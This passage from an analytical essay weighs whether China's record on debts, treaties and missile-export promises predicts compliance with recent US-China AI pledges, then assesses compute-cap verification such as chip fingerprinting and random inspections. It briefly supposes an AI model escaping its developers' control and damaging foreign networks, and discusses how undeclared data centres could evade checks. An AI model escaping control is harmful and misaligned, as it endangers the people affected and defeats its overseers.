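| Chance of paying in bad times | 90% | 25% | 20% |
| Investors' belief at the start | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Belief if it pays in good times | 11% | 85% | 4% |
| Belief if it defaults in bad times | 1% | 87% | 12% |
| Belief if it pays in bad times | 29% | 65% | 6% |
| Belief if it defaults in good times | 2% | 39% | 59% |

Investors learn little when the country pays in good times or defaults in bad ones, because they expected both. They learn much more when it pays in bad times or defaults in good ones. The country's existing reputation also affects what surprises them. If they had been 80% sure it was a stalwart, with the remaining 20% split evenly among the other types, a default in bad times would have cut that 80% to 34%.

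Investors did distinguish between borrowers in the interest rates they charged. Tomz found that, among 30 governments in 1872, past defaulters and newcomers paid more than 8%, while those with good records paid about 5.5%. Much of the gap remained after allowing for debts and export earnings. Graf von Luckner and Horn (2025) found that the penalty can also last, using data on 54,881 loans and bonds issued by 120 emerging and developing economies since 1970. Defaulters almost always kept some lenders, but their new credit fell by more than half for over a decade.

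Lenders seem to consider why a government defaulted. Dias, Richmond and Wang found that half of defaulters hit by a natural disaster regained normal access to credit within three years, whereas half of all defaulters still lacked it after seven. Herschel Grossman and John Van Huyck had already modeled this behavior in *Sovereign Debt as a Contingent Claim* (1988), where lenders forgive a default they consider excusable but stop trusting a government that repudiates its debts without good reason.

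There is also some evidence that lenders judged borrowers' risk accurately. Peter Lindert and Peter Morton studied lenders' actual returns on government debt from 1850 to 1983 and found no sign of excess returns on risky borrowers. The extra interest roughly covered the extra losses, so borrowers who looked riskier probably were. This supports using a state's record on loans to predict whether it will repay future ones, but it isn't evidence that the same record predicts compliance with arms control agreements.

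Governments often default or keep paying when economic conditions would suggest the opposite. In *Do Countries Default in "Bad Times"?*, Tomz and Wright (2007) examined defaults from 1820 to 2004 and found that only about 60% began when the economy was below its trend. Other governments kept paying through bad times. But national output is a crude measure of the pressure on a government, which may default in a growing economy because its tax revenue has collapsed.

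### Sorting a treaty record

The same method works for treaties if we ask what an ordinary state would have done in the same position. China fell short of its commitments under the Phase One trade deal during a pandemic, so the shortfall resembles a default in bad times and we learn little from it. We also learn little from China's rejection of the South China Sea ruling, since other great powers have rejected rulings they disliked. China's repeal of its charge on imported car parts, after several profitable years, resembles a debtor's repayment in good times.

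China's conduct during the Asian financial crisis is better evidence of its reliability. As neighbouring currencies collapsed in 1997 and 1998, China promised not to devalue the yuan, and it kept the promise although its exports almost stopped growing in 1998. Keeping it also served China's interests, because a devaluation might have threatened Hong Kong's currency and set off another round of devaluations across Asia. Capital controls also protected the yuan from speculators. Even so, this episode comes closer than most of China's record to showing that it keeps commitments in hard times.

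The Soviet biological weapons programme resembles a government's default on its debt in good economic times, because the Soviet Union cheated under little apparent pressure. It signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, while its relations with the United States were improving and after the United States had renounced its own biological weapons. A state that cheats under so little pressure will probably cheat under more. However, some Soviet officials apparently believed that the Americans were cheating too, so the pressure may have seemed greater to them.

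Tomz's model is hard to apply to treaties mainly because nobody publishes a measure of how badly a government wants to break one, whereas investors can look up a country's exports. Analysts who already know the outcome can easily excuse a friendly government by exaggerating the pressure it was under to break the treaty, or condemn a rival by playing that pressure down.

### What has to match

Past conduct is a good guide to a new agreement only if the circumstances that produced it still apply. At least five of them matter:

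- The gain from breaking the commitment should be similar. The economist Joel Sobel has shown that it can pay to build trust when little is at stake and exploit it when more is.
- The chance of being caught should be similar.
- The same kinds of agencies or firms should have to carry the agreement out. *State Reputation as a Public Good* argues that a country's reputation for compliance is a public good for its different domestic interests. An exporter that profits from a breach keeps the profit but bears only a small part of the damage to the country's name.
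- The leadership should be the same, or at least depend on the same supporters and want similar things.
- The state's power relative to its partners should be similar. A weak state may comply because its partners can punish it, and stop once they can't.

Agreements in different fields can have more in common than agreements in the same field. China's trouble with illegal CFC-11 factories is probably a better guide to whether it could make thousands of trawler owners obey a fishing quota than to whether its army would keep an arms treaty. Both the CFC-11 ban and the quota depend on local officials policing private businesses. The field is still a rough guide, since agreements on the same subject often involve the same ministry and inspectors.

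### China's promises on missile exports

China's record on missile exports shows how much these circumstances can change within one field. In 1991 the United States imposed sanctions over Chinese missile sales to Pakistan. China then promised to observe the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, whose strictest rules cover missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. It put the promise in writing in early 1992, and the United States lifted the sanctions.

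That September the United States agreed to sell Taiwan 150 F-16 fighters, which Beijing considered a breach of a 1982 American promise to reduce arms sales to the island. By most accounts, Chinese M-11 missiles reached Pakistan within months. American intelligence agencies later concluded that Pakistan had them, though China and Pakistan denied the transfer. Washington imposed sanctions again in 1993. The next year China promised not to export any missile "inherently capable" of the range and payload in the guidelines, which made it hard to argue that the M-11 fell just outside them. In November 2000 China promised not to help any country develop ballistic missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, and in 2002 it published a list of controlled exports.

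Under Xi, America's public accusations have mostly been about missile equipment, materials and know-how, not complete missiles. In 2023 and 2024 Washington sanctioned several Chinese companies and a Beijing research institute for supplying Pakistan's ballistic missile programme. CNN reported in 2021 that American intelligence agencies believed Saudi Arabia was building ballistic missiles with China's help. Beijing rejects the sanctions and describes its trade with such countries as normal cooperation.

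A forecast in 1995 that China would keep selling whole missiles would have been largely wrong, and a forecast in 2002 that the new controls would end Chinese help would also have been wrong. Almost all the relevant conditions have since changed. In the 1990s the sellers were state arms companies, and Washington could offer or withhold satellite launch contracts, normal trade terms and support for China's entry into the WTO. Under Xi, China is already in the WTO and is far more powerful. Many of the suppliers are now smaller firms selling goods with civilian uses, which are harder to trace than missiles.

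Because these things changed together, the contrast can't show whether Xi is more or less reliable than the leaders of the 1990s, or whether Beijing approves the recent exports or fails to stop them. If it knowingly approves help for nuclear-capable missiles, it is breaking its promise of 2000, but if it can't control the firms, the problem is capacity, as with CFC-11. Lack of control is a much less plausible explanation for the M-11s, because a state company is unlikely to have shipped whole missiles without official approval. But that delivery followed an American arms sale that Beijing saw as a broken promise, so it is better evidence of how China treats a partner it thinks has cheated than of how it treats one that has kept its word.

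## What the record says about China's AI pledges

It took about ten years to see which of China's promises on missile exports held. Its main AI pledges date from 2024 or later, and several are only months old, so for now a forecaster has to judge them by their terms and by similar older commitments.

### What China has pledged

None of the AI pledges between Beijing and Washington is a treaty. The fullest official text is *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), a one-page list from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs of the outcomes of Xi's state visit to Washington in September. AI is the seventh item.

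| Pledge | Date | Wording or content | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | November 2024, Lima | Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Political statement |
| AI dialogue | May 2026, again in September 2026 | To "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" | Political understanding |
| Incident channel | September 2026 | To "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" | Political understanding, with no start date |
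| Military decisions | November 2026, Shenzhen | No major military operation without a human involved | Known from Bessent's description |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | July 2026 | China proposed it and helped to found it | Intergovernmental body |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, promised to publish a safety framework | Voluntary company pledge |
| AI Industry Alliance commitments | December 2024 | 17 Chinese companies promised safety teams, testing and more openness | Voluntary company pledge |

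### Where the two governments' accounts differ

The two governments' accounts of the Lima statement match, but their accounts of every AI pledge since have differed. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, China announced an intergovernmental dialogue on AI without saying what it would cover. Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" and could start within four to eight weeks, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. China confirmed neither the purpose nor the timetable. On July 24, two weeks after Bessent's window closed, a Foreign Ministry spokesman said only that China was willing to carry out the leaders' consensus on AI (Global Times, *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders' AI consensus*, 2026). China had not promised a date, although a critic could call this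 a delay.

In September the two governments agreed to establish the dialogue a second time. China's text says that the next exchange "will occur in November 2026", while the White House fact sheet says "by November 2026", as quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). An October meeting would have satisfied only the American wording, while one in late November would have satisfied the Chinese wording but arguably missed the American deadline. Yonhap took the date to refer to the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. Xi raised AI there, but Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions no session of the dialogue. Until one of the governments publishes an account of a session, a careful scorer should mark this item "unknown".

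The White House also said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. China's list, published the same day, uses "AI" throughout. Nobody is likely to accuse Beijing of a breach over this, but a false alarm could begin the same way, with one side announcing an agreement in terms the other never used.

The gap is widest for the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions. Bessent described it in a television interview the day after the leaders met. According to Xinhua, Xi said that the two countries should coordinate against safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". This was one leader's proposal about AI in general, and Xinhua reports no agreement about military operations. The leaders and Vladimir Putin did issue a written declaration that day, but it dealt with nuclear risks and set no timetable for talks. Putin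 said it would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

Four questions help show how much each pledge could reveal about China's reliability: how far it departs from what China would do anyway, whether outsiders could see a breach, how much China would gain from breaching it, and which past commitment it most resembles.

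### Keeping humans in charge of weapons

The Lima statement requires little of Beijing, because the Chinese Communist Party guards its control of the armed forces closely and its leaders seem very unlikely to let a computer decide whether to start a nuclear war. The statement was still a diplomatic achievement, because China had resisted nuclear arms talks for months, as GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* points out.

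A broader commitment that China declined better shows how far it was willing to go. In September 2024 about 60 countries endorsed a document on military AI in Seoul that called for human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear weapons. China did not endorse it. Two months later it accepted the narrower Lima wording, which covers only the decision to use the weapons and leaves a government free to let AI interpret radar data or recommend a response. Governments are probably most tempted to use AI for those tasks. The Pentagon believes that China is moving towards a policy of launching its missiles on warning of an attack, and a commander with only minutes to decide will want fast analysis. Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and proposes that China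 and the United States agree on red lines.

Outsiders could hardly detect a breach of the Lima statement, since the software would be inside a secret command system. The closest precedent is its promise never to use nuclear weapons first, which is public, although China's war plans are secret. Decades without a known breach of the Lima statement would therefore be almost no evidence of China's or America's reliability.

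How much the Shenzhen understanding requires depends on which of two statements by Bessent is accurate. In one, quoted by Reuters, he said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes. In the other, he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second is easy to keep, because governments do not start major operations without a human decision. The first could be extremely hard to keep, because warships already carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically. If such systems count as AI, both navies were in breach on the day of the agreement. Neither side has explained how the understanding will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

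This resembles Xi's 2015 remark about the Spratly Islands, which also had no agreed text and did not define its main term. If a Chinese drone swarm selects its own targets in 2030, American officials may say that Xi broke a promise, and Beijing could reply that it never agreed to the wording.

### A phone that somebody has to answer

China gives up little by talking about AI, and anyone can see whether the talks take place. Chinese experts seem to want them. Xiao Qian, also at Tsinghua, warns that one country could mistake another's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, and recommends a channel for communicating about such incidents. Even an unreliable state will set up a channel that it wants.

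Using the channel honestly is a harder commitment. The September text doesn't define an incident or oblige either government to report one or answer a call. Suppose a model built by a Chinese company escapes its developers' control and damages foreign computer networks. Reporting this quickly might prevent a crisis, but it would embarrass the government and might reveal what the model can do. Beijing could gain a good deal by staying silent, and its silence would be hard to detect for a while.

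China's record with military hotlines is the nearest precedent, and it is poor. In August 2022 China cancelled several sets of military talks after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan. In February 2023 its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart just after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. China's defence ministry said Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. The two countries restored military contacts after a summit that November, but in July 2024 China suspended arms control talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

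These refusals seldom appear on lists of Chinese violations, because having a hotline does not oblige anyone to answer it. But they are more relevant to the AI channel than most of the violations listed. They suggest that Beijing treats communication as a favour it can withdraw when relations are bad, which is when an incident channel would matter most. China might act differently after an AI accident if it were the one that needed to explain itself. A channel that works in calm months will be weak evidence of reliability compared with an answered call during a crisis over Taiwan.

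### A new organisation and the companies' promises

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2025, and it was founded a year later. It is the only item in the table likely to rest on a binding founding agreement, but China designed the organisation to suit its own aims, so membership requires China to give up little or nothing.

The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China launched in 2016, is a reasonable precedent. China has about 26% of the votes, enough to block major decisions, which need 75%. The bank has nonetheless worked closely with the World Bank and broadly follows similar lending standards. In 2023 its Canadian communications chief resigned and alleged that Communist Party members dominated it. The bank denied this, and Canada froze its ties. This suggests that China can run an international body respectably when doing so raises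 its standing, but it does not show whether China would accept a limit it disliked.

One of the company pledges provides a clear test, although these pledges are not promises by the Chinese state. In Seoul in May 2024, Zhipu and 15 other companies from several countries promised to publish safety frameworks before a summit in Paris in February 2025. Each framework was to set limits on severe risks, and the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep it within those limits. This would be a real constraint, and anyone could check whether a framework had appeared by the deadline. Zhipu missed the deadline and had still not published a framework by late 2025.

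Missing the deadline broke a promise, but other signatories missed it too, including Mistral of France, so the lapse does little to set Chinese companies apart. The AI Industry Alliance commitments are less demanding. They contain no comparable public deadline, and outsiders can't easily check whether a company has a competent safety team. Some Chinese developers have also published useful work they hadn't promised, which a score based only on promises would miss. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI released a framework for managing severe risks, and that September DeepSeek included safety test results in an article in *Nature*.

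### A cap on training

If the two countries agreed not to train any AI model with more than a fixed amount of computation, that commitment would be very different from any in the table.

Whether the cap required China to do anything differently would depend on the year. American export controls limit China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent thinks China's own chips are "probably many years behind", so a high cap might restrict only American companies at first. If the largest Chinese training run used a tenth of the permitted computation, and Chinese runs grew fourfold every year, the cap would start to restrict China after about 20 months. Until then, China could comply without changing its plans, as the former Soviet states did after their factories closed. Its compliance in the first year would therefore do little to help a forecaster predict what Beijing would do in the third.

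A country that broke its pledge by secretly training a much stronger model might gain a huge lead in science, business and war while its rival stood still. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown in September, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. But the gain from a breach would be much smaller, or even negative, if the model was likely to escape its makers' control. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading Chinese foreign policy think tank, warned in an essay in May that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. If China's leaders believe this, they have less reason to cheat than the Soviet leaders had with germ weapons. But the essay is not government policy, and the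 government also wants China to lead the world in AI by 2030.

No Chinese commitment closely resembles the training cap. The most relevant precedent is China's decision to stay out of the INF Treaty, because the cap would also limit something the leadership considers vital. That decision suggests Beijing would refuse to sign, at least while it was behind in AI. Signing a cap with intrusive inspections would be better evidence of its intentions than anything it has done on AI so far.

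### Why easy pledges would not predict a hard one

By the odds formula, China's compliance with its present pledges would add little evidence that it is reliable. Suppose a reliable state has a 98% chance of keeping each pledge, and an unreliable one has a 95% chance. Suppose also that everyone would see any breach, which is a generous assumption. If China kept five of its pledges, the odds that it is reliable would rise by a factor of less than 1.2, so a reader who started at 50% would move to about 54%.

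That figure applies only to easy pledges. A training cap would differ in what China could gain, who would have to comply and how easily others could check, and these differences affect whether China's conduct on easy pledges would carry over to a cap. If only 30% of the change in the reader's estimate carried over, the estimate for the cap would rise from 50% to about 51%. These numbers are invented, but any numbers that describe easy pledges will give a similar result.

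Breaking an easy pledge would be stronger evidence than keeping one. On the same assumptions, an unreliable state is two and a half times as likely as a reliable one to break such a pledge. Even after four kept pledges, a single proven breach would put the odds at about 2.2 to 1 against reliability. China's conduct under its present pledges can therefore weaken the case for a cap more than it can strengthen it.

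### The charge that Chinese labs copied American models

In September 2026, the month of Xi's visit, the United States accused Chinese laboratories of extracting data from American AI models. The accusation concerned distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a strong model, collects the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. This can cost much less than developing the same abilities independently.

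That February, Anthropic had made the most detailed public allegation. It said DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. By its count, MiniMax held about 13 million of them and DeepSeek only about 150,000. Beijing has rejected such accusations.

Even if every detail is true, the distillation through fake accounts did not breach any Chinese AI pledge. The Lima statement is about nuclear weapons, and the September list contains only promises of talks and a channel. Such distillation breaks a company's terms of service, and perhaps American law, but those terms do not bind a foreign government. The closest state commitment is the 2015 understanding on commercial hacking, but it is not obvious that the Chinese government knowingly supported the copying, or that collecting a model's answers counts as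 stealing intellectual property.

The charge still has some bearing on trust. If it is true, several leading Chinese companies deceived a foreign supplier to catch up, and the authorities either didn't know or didn't stop them. Beijing would have to control the same companies under a training cap. The episode also suggests that the companies are under strong pressure to catch up, which would make them more tempted to break a cap. The episode is weaker evidence about the character of the Chinese state, because ambitious companies in many countries bend a competitor's rules when they expect to get away with it.

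Anthropic could detect the copying because it took place on Anthropic's own service, but a secret training run in China that broke a cap on computation would leave no such trace with an American company. A cap would also restrain a country less if its developers copied other companies' models, because they would need less computation to reach a given level of capability.

### The same questions for Washington

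The American pledges are just as easy to keep. The United States declared in 2022 that a human would remain involved in decisions on nuclear weapons, so the Lima statement required no change of policy, and China cannot inspect American command systems. Washington has also avoided broader commitments. In February 2026, it and China both declined to endorse a declaration on military AI at a conference in Spain.

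Washington's interest in the dialogue is uncertain. About a week after the September summit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). In Shenzhen, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Trump's rejection broke no promise, because the United States had agreed only to exchange views and set up a channel. But if Xi had rejected cooperation a week after agreeing to a dialogue, American sceptics would surely have cited it, so Trump's rejection belongs in the American record.

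A training cap would probably hold back the United States more than China at first, because American companies have stronger models and more of the best chips. A breach would give the United States a chance to keep or extend that lead. "Whoever wins with AI wins," Trump told reporters in September. Leaks and press coverage make a secret training run by an American company more likely to be exposed than one by a Chinese company, though they would help much less in exposing a classified military project. China would also have to consider that the next president might simply withdraw, as American presidents have done from several arms control agreements.

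### Checking instead of trusting

Many supporters of an AI agreement reply that trust is beside the point. If each side can check what the other is doing, even a government with a terrible record will comply, because it expects to be caught. Let G be what a state gains from a breach that goes unnoticed, P what it loses if the breach comes out, and d the detection probability. A state that cares only about these payoffs will comply if

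d > G / (G + P)

If a state would gain as much from an undetected breach as it would lose from being caught, inspectors need to catch a little over half of all breaches to deter it. If the gain is nine times the loss, they need to catch more than 90%. Detection also has to come early, because a penalty imposed after the model exists may not take away the advantage.

The best-known technical proposal is Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a language model. It relies on the fact that the largest models need thousands of specialised chips. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was working on. Developers would keep records of their training runs, and inspectors would choose chips at random and check that the fingerprints matched the records. Governments would also track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody could stockpile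 them secretly.

Random checks can be surprisingly powerful. If an illegal run used a share s of the declared chips and inspectors examined m of them, the chance that they would miss it is

(1 − s)^m

If a run used 1% of the chips, inspectors who examined 300 chips would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one that took part. They would not need to visit every data centre or read the models, so the method is less threatening to a government worried about spying.

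But the calculation covers only chips that inspectors know about, so an illegal run in an undeclared data centre cannot appear in the sample. Foreign governments can estimate how many chips China imports, but they know less about how many it makes, and Bessent says China is now trying to build its own supply. As that effort succeeds, outsiders will find chips harder to count unless China lets inspectors into its factories.

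Other checks could fill some of the gaps. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways to verify compliance. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. The paper concludes that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI development, but that many of the tools do not exist yet or have not been tested against serious attempts to defeat them.

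Using several layers helps to the extent that they work independently. If each had an independent 40% chance of catching a breach, all six together would catch about 95% of breaches. But a well-hidden site might escape all of them. If a cheating state had a 20% chance of building a site that no layer could detect, the detection rate would fall to about 76%.

Sceptics have good reasons to doubt that even this is achievable. One is the R Street Institute's point that forbidden and permitted research look alike from outside. Another is that better methods keep reducing the computation a given ability requires. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in the field, estimated in 2024 that this requirement had halved about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a developer could match an earlier model with an eighth of the computation, so a fixed cap would allow steadily stronger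 models and a cheat could hide in a smaller building. Some modern training also consists largely of a model attempting problems and learning from the results, which can look much like ordinary customer use.

These objections are stronger against a general ban on dangerous research than against a cap on the largest training runs, which need a great deal of equipment and electricity, though inspectors would have to lower the cap regularly. The disagreement is also partly about G. If the first country to build a superior system wins everything, as Trump's remark implies, almost no inspection regime could deter cheating. But if an uncontrolled system would endanger its own makers, a moderate chance of detection might be enough to deter them.

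Inspections also need both governments' consent. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai writes that China would not accept compliance frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". She supports exchanges on incident reports and model-testing methods. Xiao considers a sweeping framework unrealistic and prefers cooperation in narrow areas where the two countries' interests overlap. Neither speaks for the government, but their views suggest that China would reject a proposal written in Washington for inspectors to enter Chinese data centres.

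### What a record adds to partial verification

Most realistic arrangements would catch some breaches and miss others. The chance of a breach that nobody notices is then the chance that the state cheats, v, times the chance that inspectors miss it:

v × (1 − d)

Suppose a government will accept a 5% risk of an unnoticed breach. With no verification, it needs to believe that v, the probability that the other state cheats, is 5% or less. If inspectors catch 76% of breaches, v can be as high as about 21%. If they catch 95%, the risk stays within 5% even if the state is certain to cheat, so its record no longer matters for this purpose.

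In the middle case a compliance record still matters, but a shorter one is enough. About 13 clean, comparable and well-monitored agreements would rule out a breach rate above 21% with 95% confidence, while ruling out a rate above 5% would take nearly 60. China has no such agreements on AI, so its record can't yet meet even the lower standard.

The record can also help negotiators decide what to check. In the CFC-11 case and perhaps in recent missile exports, the violations seem to have come from private companies that the Chinese state did not control. If that is the main danger under a training cap, inspectors should concentrate on commercial data centres and ask how provincial officials enforce the rules. If the main danger is a secret state programme like the Soviet one, they should put more effort into tracing chips and protecting whistleblowers. Negotiators cannot tell which danger is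 greater from a list of kept and broken promises, but the details of each case offer some guidance.

A state's past treatment of inspectors also becomes more relevant. China has received hundreds of inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it also bargained hard to limit on-site inspections under the nuclear test ban. This record suggests that China would bargain over access in an AI agreement and then largely honour the terms it accepted, though nobody has tested this at sites it considers strategic.

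A small verified agreement could start to provide better evidence. The two countries might begin by declaring their largest data centres and allowing a few random checks, long before agreeing on a cap. The agencies, companies and inspection methods would be much the same as under a later cap, and both sides would have a rough idea of how many breaches they were missing. Good conduct at this stage would not prove that a government was reliable, because it might behave well while little was at stake and cheat later. But refusing an agreed check, or giving records that did not match the chips, would be a warning before either side had given up anything important.
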